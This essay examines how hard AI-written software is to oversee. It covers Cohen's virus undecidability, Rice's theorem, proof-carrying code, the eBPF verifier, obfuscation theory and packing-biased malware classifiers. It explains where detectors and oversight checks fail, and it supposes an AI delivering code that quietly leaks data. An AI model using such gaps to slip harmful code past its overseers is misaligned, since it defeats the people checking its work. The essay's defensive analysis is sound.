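# Machine-checkable and human-interpreted AI outputs: how hard each is to oversee

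## Two ways to check an AI's output, and the claim that code is the easy case

Overseeing an AI system includes checking its output before anyone relies on it, and the method depends on the kind of output. If a model writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, a program checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof. *How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis*, an essay on AI-written software, points out that this kind of theorem prover is deterministic software with no AI in it, so the same proof always gets the same verdict. If a model writes a research proposal, specialists have to read it and judge whether the question is worth the money and whether the planned experiment could answer it, and they may well disagree.

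The Lean proof is a *machine-checkable output*, one that a program can judge correct or incorrect against a stated specification. The proposal is a *human-interpreted output*, one whose quality or meaning must be judged by a person or by a model standing in for a person. People often class computer code as machine-checkable, which easily leads to the view that malicious code, or malware (code that does harm its user or owner has not authorised), is easy to recognise. If that view is right, automatic tools can do much of the oversight of AI-written software; otherwise, the software needs to be read as warily as an argument.

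### What a checker needs

A *specification* is a precise statement of what an output must satisfy, and a *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects an output against it. *Who Watches the Watchers*, a blog post about a compression program verified in Lean, gives a short example of a specification: for any data under one gigabyte, compressing the data and then decompressing the result returns the original. Lean can prove this for all such data at once, while trial runs can test only some of it. However, the proof guarantees only what the specification states. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this specification, even though they compress nothing.

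A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that violates the specification, even if it also rejects good outputs. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. It is harder to build a sound checker that accepts enough good outputs to be worth running.

Soundness also depends on what the specification covers. *When is a Verified Program Secure?* (2026), a post from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, defines a correct program as one that meets its specification, then describes a security problem that this definition does not cover. Modern processors execute some instructions speculatively, before it is certain that the program needs them. Whether this leaks secrets depends on the hardware as well as the program, so a proof about the program alone cannot rule out a leak.

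Someone must also write the specification. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls pure mathematics the best case. The statement of a famous problem such as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, is already a rigorous specification. Mathematicians have audited it for decades, and it is straightforward to translate into Lean. In most other fields, Kruer argues, few people are both experts in the subject and skilled at specification, and writing the specification can take far more work than writing the program from an informal description. Kruer's example is processor design, where a typical project has about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. This ratio is anecdotal, and it is probably near the top of the range for engineering because errors are unusually serious in chip-making.

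### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, use a related distinction between tasks rather than outputs, which they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A *fuzzy task*, such as saying what a research paper implies, has no clear success criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

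Crispness is a matter of degree, and a task that looks crisp from outside can require many judgement calls. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, give the example of automated red teaming, in which AI agents search for bad behaviour in another model. The agents run code and report results, but a person or an AI also has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a test environment, interpret what the model did there and decide how to present it.

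Fuzzy tasks also differ in how well people judge them. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, although few could write down exactly what makes the answer right. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task *hard to supervise* when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Their example is nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a light-carrying aether that does not exist. They worry most about the combined safety assessment of a new model, which depends on several hard-to-supervise tasks.

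A human-interpreted output therefore need not be hard to oversee. Code can also be hard to inspect even when writing it is a crisp task. Writing code for an experiment is crisp because researchers can run the experiment and look at the results. Deciding whether the same code also does something it should not is a different task, and whether that task is crisp has to be judged separately.

### The claim at its strongest

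The argument that code is easy to check starts from the fact that a program's behaviour comes from instructions an analyst can, in principle, obtain and read. The analyst can also run the program on an isolated machine, record which files it opens and which servers it contacts, and repeat the test with different inputs if doubt remains. An argument that an AI model is safe cannot be run and tested this way, and it may rest on an unstated premise or selective evidence. By this reasoning, a malicious program should be easier to classify than a misleading argument.

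Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the broader optimistic premise that many tasks are far easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

The Instagram example also shows where the claim needs to be more precise. A visitor who loads the page can see that the visible functions work, but not whether the server also copies passwords to a stranger. Both questions are about the same code, and "malicious code is easy to recognise" could refer to at least three different tasks.

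- *Recognition* is deciding whether a file is a piece of malware that analysts already know. For an exact copy, this is a comparison against a catalogue and about as crisp as a task can be.
- *Confirmation* is deciding whether a specific accusation against a program is true, for instance that a certain line sends the user's passwords to an outside server when a certain message arrives. The examiner knows where to look and what to try.
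- *Certification* is establishing that a program contains nothing malicious. The examiner has no accusation to start from and must rule out every kind of harm in every situation the program could meet.

The explicitness of code helps with all three, but very unevenly. Running a program shows what it did on that run, which may be all the examiner needs for confirmation. For certification, that run is one sample from an enormous number of possible runs. Sun, Barrett and Koyejo make a similar point about ordinary correctness in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests*, where they argue that a finite set of tests cannot separate correct code from code that is merely plausible.

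### Is checking easier than making?

The claim about code rests on a general principle that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on how people might oversee systems more capable than themselves, Leike (2023) argued that this principle holds across many domains. For example, people can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, or choose a smartphone they couldn't build. Leike conceded some exceptions, notably in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

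John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the principle is appealing because people judge it from a biased sample. His post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* begins with P versus NP, an open question in theoretical computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. Wentworth points out that NP problems are easy to verify by definition. The familiar examples therefore show only that checking is easier than solving among problems selected for being easy to check.

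He then gives a problem outside the group. Writing a program that halts (finishes instead of running forever) is trivial, but whether an arbitrary program halts is *undecidable*, meaning no program can answer the question correctly for every input.

A commenter replied that the intuition comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. The commenter argued that the halting example relies on awkward cases that a customer need not accept. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that is barely taller than that can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who orders a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

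Wentworth disagreed that borderline cases were the issue. He answered that verification becomes hard when there may be an adversary, because the verifier then has to be right about any input the adversary might choose. He said reviewing looks easier than writing only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Similarly, he argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

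A further reply defended the principle more precisely. It granted that telling whether code has a security problem is extremely hard, but argued that verifying a *correct claim* that it has one is usually quite easy. Because attackers can concentrate on a single spot while defenders must cover everything, it makes sense for AI systems to search for problems and for people to confirm what they find. Leike had described the same division of labour. People are not very good at finding bugs in a large code base, but if a second model identifies the line and the input that triggers the fault, a person can check it.

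There is some evidence that such help works. Leike reported an experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries, some of which contained a subtle flaw that a person had planted. Participants found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a language model. He described the effect as still subtle, and finding flaws in summaries is quite different from finding a hidden function in software. In the thread under Wentworth's post, the defender of the principle also looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that misbehave. The defender found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. The sceptical reply was that a trick too subtle to confirm would mostly go unnoticed, so a shortage of known examples proves little. This worry is weaker for software than for most subjects because,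 as the defender noted, a person who doubts the explanation of a vulnerability can ask for a demonstration of the attack.

### Why a confirmed flaw does not certify the rest

The reply makes a good case for confirmation. It does much less for certification, and the reason lies in the logical form of the two questions. Write H(*p*, *x*) for "program *p* does unauthorised harm in situation *x*", where *x* includes the input, the date, the machine and anything else that affects the program's behaviour. An accuser asserts that

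there exists an *x* such that H(*p*, *x*),

and can prove it by handing over one such *x*. A person who certifies the program asserts that

for every *x*, not H(*p*, *x*),

and no single *x* can prove that. A thousand harmless runs leave the remaining situations open. So does a thousandth round of finding a bug and repairing it, which is what another commenter objected in the same thread: an AI that points out problems one after another never brings anyone to the point where they have reason to believe that there are none left. Leike's own account contains the same condition. He said that a person with an AI assistant could evaluate a large code base if the assistant were perfect at finding the bugs, and he acknowledged that a real one might not find them all.

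The thread raised two ways around the difficulty, both of which shift work from the checker to whoever writes the program. The first is to demand a proof along with the program. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, but a machine can routinely check a *proof* that it does. People use the word "verification" for both activities, which accounts for some of the disagreement. The second is to accept only programs of a kind that is easy to check. For example, a rule that accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls (functions that call themselves) is a sound checker for halting, but it rejects a vast number of other programs that would also halt. An overseer who commissions software from an AI system can impose either condition, but an analyst who must judge files from strangers usually cannot. Neither condition helps until somebody has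 specified what counts as harm.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano a belief that verification is generally easy, and traced much of their disagreement about AI to that belief. Some commenters rejected this description. One pointed out that "verification is easy" and "verification is easier than generation" are different claims. Inspecting a million lines of code, for example, may take a tenth of the labour of writing them and still be more than anyone will pay for. Wentworth denied believing that most important properties are hard to verify. His argument needs only one property that is both necessary for safety and hard to verify, because one is enough to prevent safe delegation. In software, "contains nothing malicious" is plausibly such a property.

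### Measuring a detector that makes mistakes

In practice most security tools do not certify anything. They sort files into suspicious and unsuspicious, and they make errors in both directions. A *false negative* is a bad item that the detector passes as good. A *false positive* is a good item that it flags as bad. Consider an invented collection of 1,000 files, of which 20 are malicious, and a detector with these results:

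| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, the share of bad items among all items examined, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. *Recall* is the share of all bad items that the detector catches, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false-negative rate is one minus recall, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 18 out of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three in four flagged files are therefore harmless, even though the detector wrongly flags only 5% of clean files. Overall accuracy is a poor guide in such a collection, because this detector is right about 949 files, while a useless one that flagged nothing would be right about 980.

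Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 500 of the 1,000 files were malicious and the detector erred at the same rates, it would catch 450, miss 50 and wrongly flag 25, so precision would rise to about 95%. But 50 of the 525 files it passed would be malicious, compared with 2 of 933 in the original collection. Precision measured on a test set with plenty of malware is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms the same tool will raise on ordinary software, where malware may be rare.

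By the same measures, a pass lowers the chance that a file in the original collection is malicious from 2% to about 0.2%. That is good enough for many purposes, and it is what defenders of delegation have in mind when they ask only for a reasonable chance of catching a cheat. But the figure holds only for files like those in the collection. Wentworth's adversary chooses what to submit, and one who submits files like the 10% of malicious ones that the detector misses will evade it more than 10% of the time.

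### Where AI systems do well

AI systems also tend to be better at tasks whose output a program can check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a program can tell success from failure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, added more open-ended work to its tests in November 2026. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's own account in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the full title that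 these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. But how well AI performs a task is separate from how easy its output is to oversee. These papers needed human interpretation, yet reviewers had little trouble judging them because they were plainly not good enough. Papers that look good enough but are wrong will be harder to judge.

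## Cohen's proof that no program can detect every virus

Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first experiments with computer viruses, proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. The problem is undecidable, like the problem of whether an arbitrary program halts. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed copy. The definition does not mention damage.

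### The contradiction

Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector, D. It takes the text of any program, always finishes, and correctly returns "virus" or "not a virus". Now define a program C that contains D as a subroutine and does the following:

1. Run D on the text of C itself.
2. If D returns "virus", stop.
3. If D returns "not a virus", infect another program.

If D returns "virus", C stops without infecting anything, so C is not a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another program, so C is a virus and D is wrong. Therefore, no D can be right about every program. Step 1 is possible because a program can work with its own text, which is a standard result in computability theory.

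The argument does not depend on how D works, so it also applies to a detector built on a language model, provided that C can run it.

*Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, a survey by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, mentions a small gap that Franz Steinparz pointed out in 1991. If the detector D is itself a virus, C infects something just by running D, and "virus" is then the correct answer for C. So the argument strictly excludes only detectors that are not viruses. Cohen gave a different, more formal proof in 1989. It shows that a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem.

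Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), gives a readable version of that second proof. Take any program P and build a new program that first runs P, diverting everything P writes to temporary copies, and then infects a file. The new program is a virus exactly when P halts. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which no program can do. The instruction that infects the file may be easy to find, but the detector still has to work out whether the program ever reaches it.

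Cohen also considered detecting a virus by its behaviour. A virus may act only on particular inputs, so the observer would need to know which inputs to try, and finding them still requires analysing the program's text.

### What Rice's theorem covers

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's doctoral dissertation of 1951, extends the result to almost any question about what a program computes. Write φ*ₚ* for the function that program *p* computes, that is, the output it gives for each input, with no output where it runs forever. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on this function:

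if φ*ₚ* = φ*_q*, then *p* has the property exactly when *q* has it.

A property is *trivial* if every program has it or none does. By the theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. Examples include halting on every input, returning zero on some input, and computing the same function as a given reference program. Sending the password file to an outside address on some input is another example if network traffic counts as output.

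The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop or a particular sequence of bytes. A virus scanner that searches for byte sequences from known malware therefore solves a decidable problem, but not the problem of deciding whether a file is a virus. The theorem also does not cover whether a program finishes within a thousand steps on a given input, since anyone can check by running it for that many steps.

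Self-copying, taken strictly, also falls outside Rice's theorem. Adding a comment to a program that writes out its own text produces a new program that still writes out the original text, without the comment. The new program computes the same function as the original but no longer copies itself. Self-copying is therefore not a semantic property, so Cohen's theorem needs its own proof.

### A virus that no program detects without false alarms

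Cohen proved that every detector misjudges at least one program. His proof does not rule out a perfect detector for each particular virus once somebody has caught and studied it. Cohen wrote that a suitable scheme could detect any particular virus.

David Chess and Steve White showed in 2000 that for some viruses, no program can detect every copy without also raising false alarms. Juan Tapiador's blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (3OHA, 2024) explains their argument. Chess and White treat a virus as a family of programs in which every member eventually produces every other, which models malware that rewrites itself as it spreads. In the family they construct, each member contains a replaceable test and spreads only if the test returns "no" on that member's own text. Given any detector for the family, consider the version that uses the detector as its test. If the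 detector flags this version, the version does not spread, so it is not in the family and the detector has raised a false alarm. If the detector does not flag it, the version spreads, and the detector has missed a member.

The order of the claim is now reversed: there is one virus of which every detector misjudges some version. Selçuk and colleagues point out that this holds even if the detector may answer either way on programs infected with some other virus. Chess and White ruled out a detector that catches every version with no false positives, "even if you have a copy of the virus in hand", but they did not rule out a detector that catches them all and also flags some harmless programs.

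Recognising known malware is therefore not always as clear-cut as matching exact copies. For some families of malware that rewrites itself, no error-free method of recognition exists.

### Decidable, but slow in the worst case

These proofs assume a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so an analyst could in principle simulate a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it would repeat forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for real machines, but this method is useless in practice because there are too many states. Evans's example, a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, can be in 2¹³¹⁰⁷² states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (Evans mistakenly gives 81).

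Detection probably remains hard under realistic limits. Spinellis (2002), in the draft of *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete*, considers a known virus of limited length that changes as it copies itself. Whether a given file is one of its descendants is decidable, but the problem is *NP-complete*. A fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, so there is probably none.

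Spinellis's proof uses an NP-complete problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A formula with *N* variables has 2*ᴺ* possible assignments. Spinellis describes a virus that tests one assignment per generation and records whether any has succeeded. A certain file is a descendant of the original virus only if some assignment works, so a fast and perfect identifier would also solve the formula problem quickly.

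Spinellis also explains why this need not be a problem for a practical scanner. A detector could ignore the success record and flag every file that otherwise matches the virus's form. It would run in time proportional to the file's length, and its only drawback would be flagging some files that the virus could never produce. Hardly any legitimate programs would have that form, so users would probably accept the occasional false alarm.

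Bueno, Compton and colleagues, in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (2013), reach a similar result for programs that unpack hidden code while running. Whether a program ever does this is undecidable in general, but whether it can do so within a stated number of steps is NP-complete. They argue that security researchers have been too quick to treat such results as conclusive, and they point to progress in hardware verification. In the early 1980s, tools that check every reachable state of a circuit could handle about 16 one-bit memory elements. Later tools represented large sets of states together and left out irrelevant detail. By 2013, the best one could handle around 5,000 elements. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the circuits that engineers design are often much easier to check.

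The comparison is encouraging only up to a point. Circuit designers want their designs to pass verification and can simplify them to help, whereas malware authors want analysis to fail. They can make a file more like the hard cases through obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to make it harder to understand.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a detector that always answers and is right about every program. They don't show how often a detector errs on the programs people actually run, and Cohen suggested tolerating both false positives and false negatives to catch a large number of viruses. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool that compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour. Its designers proved that perfect matching is undecidable, yet the tool caught all 14 variants of two families of email worm. It missed all seven variants of a third family because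 the prototype could not handle calls to a particular software library, a limitation unrelated to undecidability.

A second option is to give up on accepting every good program. Three things would be desirable in a checker for a property such as "never reads memory it should not":

- it always gives an answer;
- it never accepts a program that violates the property (soundness);
- it never rejects a program that satisfies the property (*completeness*).

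When the property is undecidable, no checker can be sound, be complete and always produce a result. A sound checker that always produces a result must therefore reject some programs that have the property, and its designers try to keep those programs few and easy to rewrite.

Programmers use checkers of this kind every day. Many languages have a *type system*, a set of rules about which kinds of value may appear where, which a type checker applies before the code runs. If a function is declared to return a number but one branch returns a piece of text, a typical type checker rejects it, even if the condition for that branch is never true. The checker tests whether the code follows rules that exclude the error, which is a decidable question, rather than whether the error could really occur.

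### Proof-carrying code

Type rules are fixed in advance and fairly simple. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a way to check more demanding properties without requiring the receiver to do the difficult reasoning.

The receiver first publishes a safety policy, which states precisely what foreign code may do. The producer writes the program and derives from it a logical formula, the *verification condition*, designed so that the program obeys the policy if the formula can be proved. The producer then proves the formula and sends the proof with the code. The receiver derives the formula again from the code that arrived and checks that the proof is valid for that formula. If the check succeeds, the receiver can run the code at full speed with no further monitoring.

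The receiver has to trust the policy and the checker, but not the producer. If someone alters the code or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The checker can be small. Necula estimates that a simple implementation of its central rules takes a couple of pages.

Rice's theorem does not rule out this method, because the receiver only checks a proof and rejects any program that arrives without one, even if the program is safe. In an earlier paper on the method, Necula and Lee call generating the proofs its main practical difficulty. Programs with loops are especially hard to prove safe, because the producer has to find a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Necula doubted that proving programs in this way would scale to realistic sizes, and thought it more promising to have compilers produce the proofs as they translate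 the code.

The guarantee covers only what the policy states. Necula's main example is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list. The proof establishes that the routine reads only valid memory and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer, but not that the integer is the correct sum. Appel and Felten (2001) describe the early system's policy as simple memory safety, which limited the addresses a program could read, write and execute. They set out to specify a wider variety of policies, but someone has to write each of those too.

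### What a sound checker costs

Linux's eBPF system is a practical example of this trade-off. It lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could do serious damage. Before a program runs, a checker called the verifier must establish that the program uses memory safely and always terminates.

The verifier works with approximations, so it rejects some safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 code changes that developers of popular eBPF projects made to get safe programs past it. The most common fix, used in 27 cases, was to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits. One project had to split its code into seven linked programs. Finding the fix can also be laborious. According to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026),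 the error message identifies the instruction where verification stopped, but the problem arose earlier, so the developer has to reconstruct the missing step by hand.

Proofs can get some of the rejected programs accepted. In a proposal to the Linux developers titled *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, Hao Sun (2025) suggested that software outside the kernel should do the difficult reasoning when the verifier gets stuck, then return a proof for the kernel to check. Sun reported that this would allow 403 of 512 rejected programs (79%) to pass. Replying on the mailing list, Alexei Starovoitov (2025) asked why Sun's collection contained about 1,500 program files when the paper mentioned 512, and observed that many of the failures were similar. The 79% may therefore reflect a few common problems more than the range of programs that developers write.

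The checker itself may also be faulty, because even a sound design can be implemented incorrectly. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that a logical bug in the verifier can let unsafe or malicious programs through, and that the verifier is large and changes with every kernel release. Replacing difficult analysis with proof checking reduces this risk without removing it. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the existing in-kernel proof checker, found during work on a formally verified proof checker for eBPF. Some of these bugs could lead the existing checker to accept unsafe programs.

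Cohen argued more generally in 1987 that security policies which err on the side of caution, and so block some legitimate sharing, tend to make a system less and less usable and push it towards complete isolation. Such caution is less of a problem for an overseer when an AI writes the software, because the AI can revise a rejected program and try again.

### "Malicious" is not yet a property

All of these methods need a property to check, and Cohen's definition of a virus does not separate malicious programs from harmless ones. He gives the example of a program that asks the user for permission, compresses other programs to save disk space, and adds a copy of itself to each so that they can still run. It is a virus by his definition, although it does only what the user agreed to. He also counts a compiler that compiles a new version of itself as a virus. Under this definition, a program that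 deletes every file on the machine is not a virus if it doesn't copy itself.

Defining malware by harm is harder. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker the owner chose to install, or a trade-off the user knowingly accepted. The instructions might be identical in all three cases. No analysis of the program alone can tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power, because the difference lies in what the owner agreed to. This obstacle is separate from undecidability. Disputes over the word "malicious" are often about this kind of permission.

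Someone therefore has to replace "malicious" with a property a checker can use. "Never opens a network connection" is precise, and a sound checker could enforce it, but that checker would reject every web browser. "Sends no data without the user's consent" is closer to what people want, but checking it requires a record of what the user consented to and a rule for applying that record to each kind of data.

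Once such a property exists, an overseer can also enforce it while the program runs. Evans notes that the impossibility results do not apply to tools that intervene in a program's behaviour, and that there is no theoretical reason why such a tool could not be perfect. The tool can block a forbidden action when the program attempts it, without having to predict whether the program ever will. Evans sees the difficulty as defining malicious behaviour precisely enough to stop all of it without also stopping useful programs.

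Limiting what a program can do is easier when its job is narrow. A company that asks an AI system for a payroll tool can specify in advance that the tool may read two named files and contact one server, and block everything else. But those limits would not stop the tool from sending that server the wrong employee's salary.

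## Program obfuscation: code that runs but resists reading

To find out in advance whether a payroll tool will send the wrong salary, someone has to read its code. Whoever wrote the tool can make the code hard to read, without changing what it does, through obfuscation. A common form, *packing*, compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it at run time. An analyst who opens a packed file without running it sees little more than that routine and a block of random-looking bytes.

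Honest developers also obfuscate their code. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010, revised from a 2001 paper) imagine an inventor who wants to sell software that uses her faster method of factoring large numbers without revealing the method. Companies also obfuscate to stop people from getting round their licences. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) add that packing makes files smaller, quicker to distribute and harder to tamper with.

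Packing is therefore weak evidence of malice. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined files that a security company had collected from its customers between 2015 and 2018. At least 75% of the malicious files were packed, but so were up to 50% of the harmless ones. The paper also cites a study by Rahbarinia and colleagues of three million downloads from 2014, in which 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the harmless ones were packed.

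### Virtual black-box obfuscation

Everyday obfuscation does not guarantee any limit on what a determined reader can recover. Cryptographers have tried to define such a guarantee. Under the most ambitious definition, *virtual black-box obfuscation*, an inspector can learn nothing from the obfuscated code beyond what they could learn by running the program on chosen inputs and observing only the outputs.

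In symbols, an obfuscator *O* turns a program *P* of size *n* into *O*(*P*), which computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. For every efficient inspector *A* who reads *O*(*P*) and answers yes (1) or no (0), there must be an efficient *S* who can only query *P*, such that for every *P*

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᴾ(*n*) = 1]| ≤ ε(*n*).

"Efficient" means running in polynomial time, the superscript means that *S* has only query access to *P*, and ε(*n*) eventually becomes smaller than one over any polynomial in *n*. If an obfuscator could do this for every program, reading obfuscated code would be useless to an overseer, who could only test the program.

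Barak and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator exists. Their proof uses the fact that a program's text, unlike a sealed machine, can be fed to another program. Take two secret strings, α and β, each *k* bits long. Program *C* returns β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program *D* takes another program as input and returns 1 only if that program turns α into β. Anyone who has the text of both, however scrambled, can run *D* on *C* and get 1. Someone who can only query sealed copies would have to guess α, with a chance of roughly 2⁻ᵏ per attempt, and so cannot tell *C* from a program that always returns zeros. Merging *C* and *D* gives a single program that no obfuscator can protect.

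The proof needs no unproved assumption for programs that accept inputs of any length. For circuits, which are programs with inputs of a fixed size, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. But an efficient circuit obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function, so efficient circuit obfuscators are impossible whether or not one-way functions exist.

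The theorem helps inspectors only a little. It shows that the code of some programs, however it is obfuscated, reveals more than testing could. In the family that Barak and colleagues construct, an inspector can recover the complete original source from any program that computes the same function. But they call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and the theorem gives no reason to think that real malware resembles it. An obfuscator also doesn't have to meet the theorem's strict standard to defeat an analyst who has an hour to examine a file.

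They also looked for a counterpart to Rice's theorem for circuits. They conjectured that if an efficient inspector can decide some property of what a circuit computes by reading the circuit, it could also do so with queries alone. They left this conjecture open but, again assuming one-way functions exist, refuted a more general version in which the inspector knows beforehand that the circuit comes from a restricted collection. Reading a program can therefore reveal much more than testing it, at least when the reader knows what kind of program to expect.

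### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* requires only that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient inspector can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. For every efficient *A*, and all circuits *C*₁ and *C*₂ of size *n* that give the same output on every input,

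|Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₁)) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₂)) = 1]| ≤ ε(*n*).

For years, every proposed way of achieving this rested on new assumptions made for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that it is possible for all circuits of polynomial size if four older assumptions hold:

- a Diffie–Hellman-type problem is hard in certain paired groups (SXDH);
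- linear equations with a small error in each one look random (LWE);
- linear equations with large errors in only a few of them also look random (LPN over large fields);
- a generator can stretch a short random string into a longer random-looking one, even though each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits.

The theorem assumes these problems are hard even for attackers with subexponential time, which is more than polynomial time but much less than trying every key would take. All four problems come from well-studied areas, and cryptographers had already used them for other purposes, but no one has proved that they are hard.

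Someone who inspects such a program learns nothing about how its author wrote it beyond what its function and size reveal. Comments, variable names and the choice between two equivalent methods disappear. But the definition does not require the result to be hard to read. An obfuscator that replaced every program with one standard version for its function and size would satisfy it, even if that version were easy to read. By itself, the definition also provides no guarantee about two programs that behave differently, such as a clean payroll tool and one that copies salaries to a stranger.

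Ball and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit on AI oversight in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter for some language models can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering the outputs is also intractable in some settings.

Nobody can yet apply indistinguishability obfuscation to useful software. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, still described it as "far from practical" in a June 2026 revision. They estimate that their method makes one step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but another step still dominates the running time. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, notes on a podcast with Ethereum Foundation developers, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If that means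 four input bits, an inspector could try all 16 inputs. The same team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, includes a 2026 goal of obfuscating at least 64 bits.

The obfuscated code that analysts see today comes from ordinary tools that no such theorem covers, so researchers have to measure how well it resists reading.

### Classifiers that learn to detect packing

Many malware detectors classify files without running them, because running every file safely takes a lot of computing power. These classifiers learn from labelled examples, using features such as byte sequences, file headers and embedded text. Aghakhani and colleagues studied what such classifiers can learn from packed files.

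The researchers assembled 50,724 Windows programs and used records of how the programs behaved to check which were malicious. They then packed these programs with widely used packers to produce another 341,444 files, so they knew both the packer and the label for each new file. They tried several kinds of classifier and reported mainly on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

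When Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless files, it flagged many packed harmless files as malicious. The rule "packed means malicious" was always correct in that training set, and it is much easier to learn than anything about behaviour. In another experiment, they used one group of packers for the harmless files and a different group for the malware. The classifier learned to recognise the packers and labelled new files by packer, whatever the files contained.

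With a better balance of packed files in training, both kinds of error stayed fairly low. This surprised the researchers, since many experts assumed that packing destroys all useful information. Packers often leave traces of the original file, although these traces may be unrelated to harmful behaviour. The traces also helped little with unfamiliar packers. When the researchers left out one packer at a time from training and then tested on it, the false-positive rates for three of the packers reached 44%, 47% and 83%. A classifier trained on all the packers in the laboratory collection missed 42% of the packed malware in the original collection.

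Commercial products had the same bias. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10 with a commercial packer and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of security products. More than ten products flagged 564 of them (92%). Researchers often use VirusTotal's verdicts to label training data, so classifiers trained on these false alarms can learn the same mistake.

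The products behind these results have changed since 2020, but more recent work on research classifiers finds a similar weakness. Mohammed and Zhang used the 2020 collection to train two newer types of classifier on six mixtures of files. Packed malware made up half of each mixture, while the harmless half ranged from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate, but 85–90% of their most important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour.

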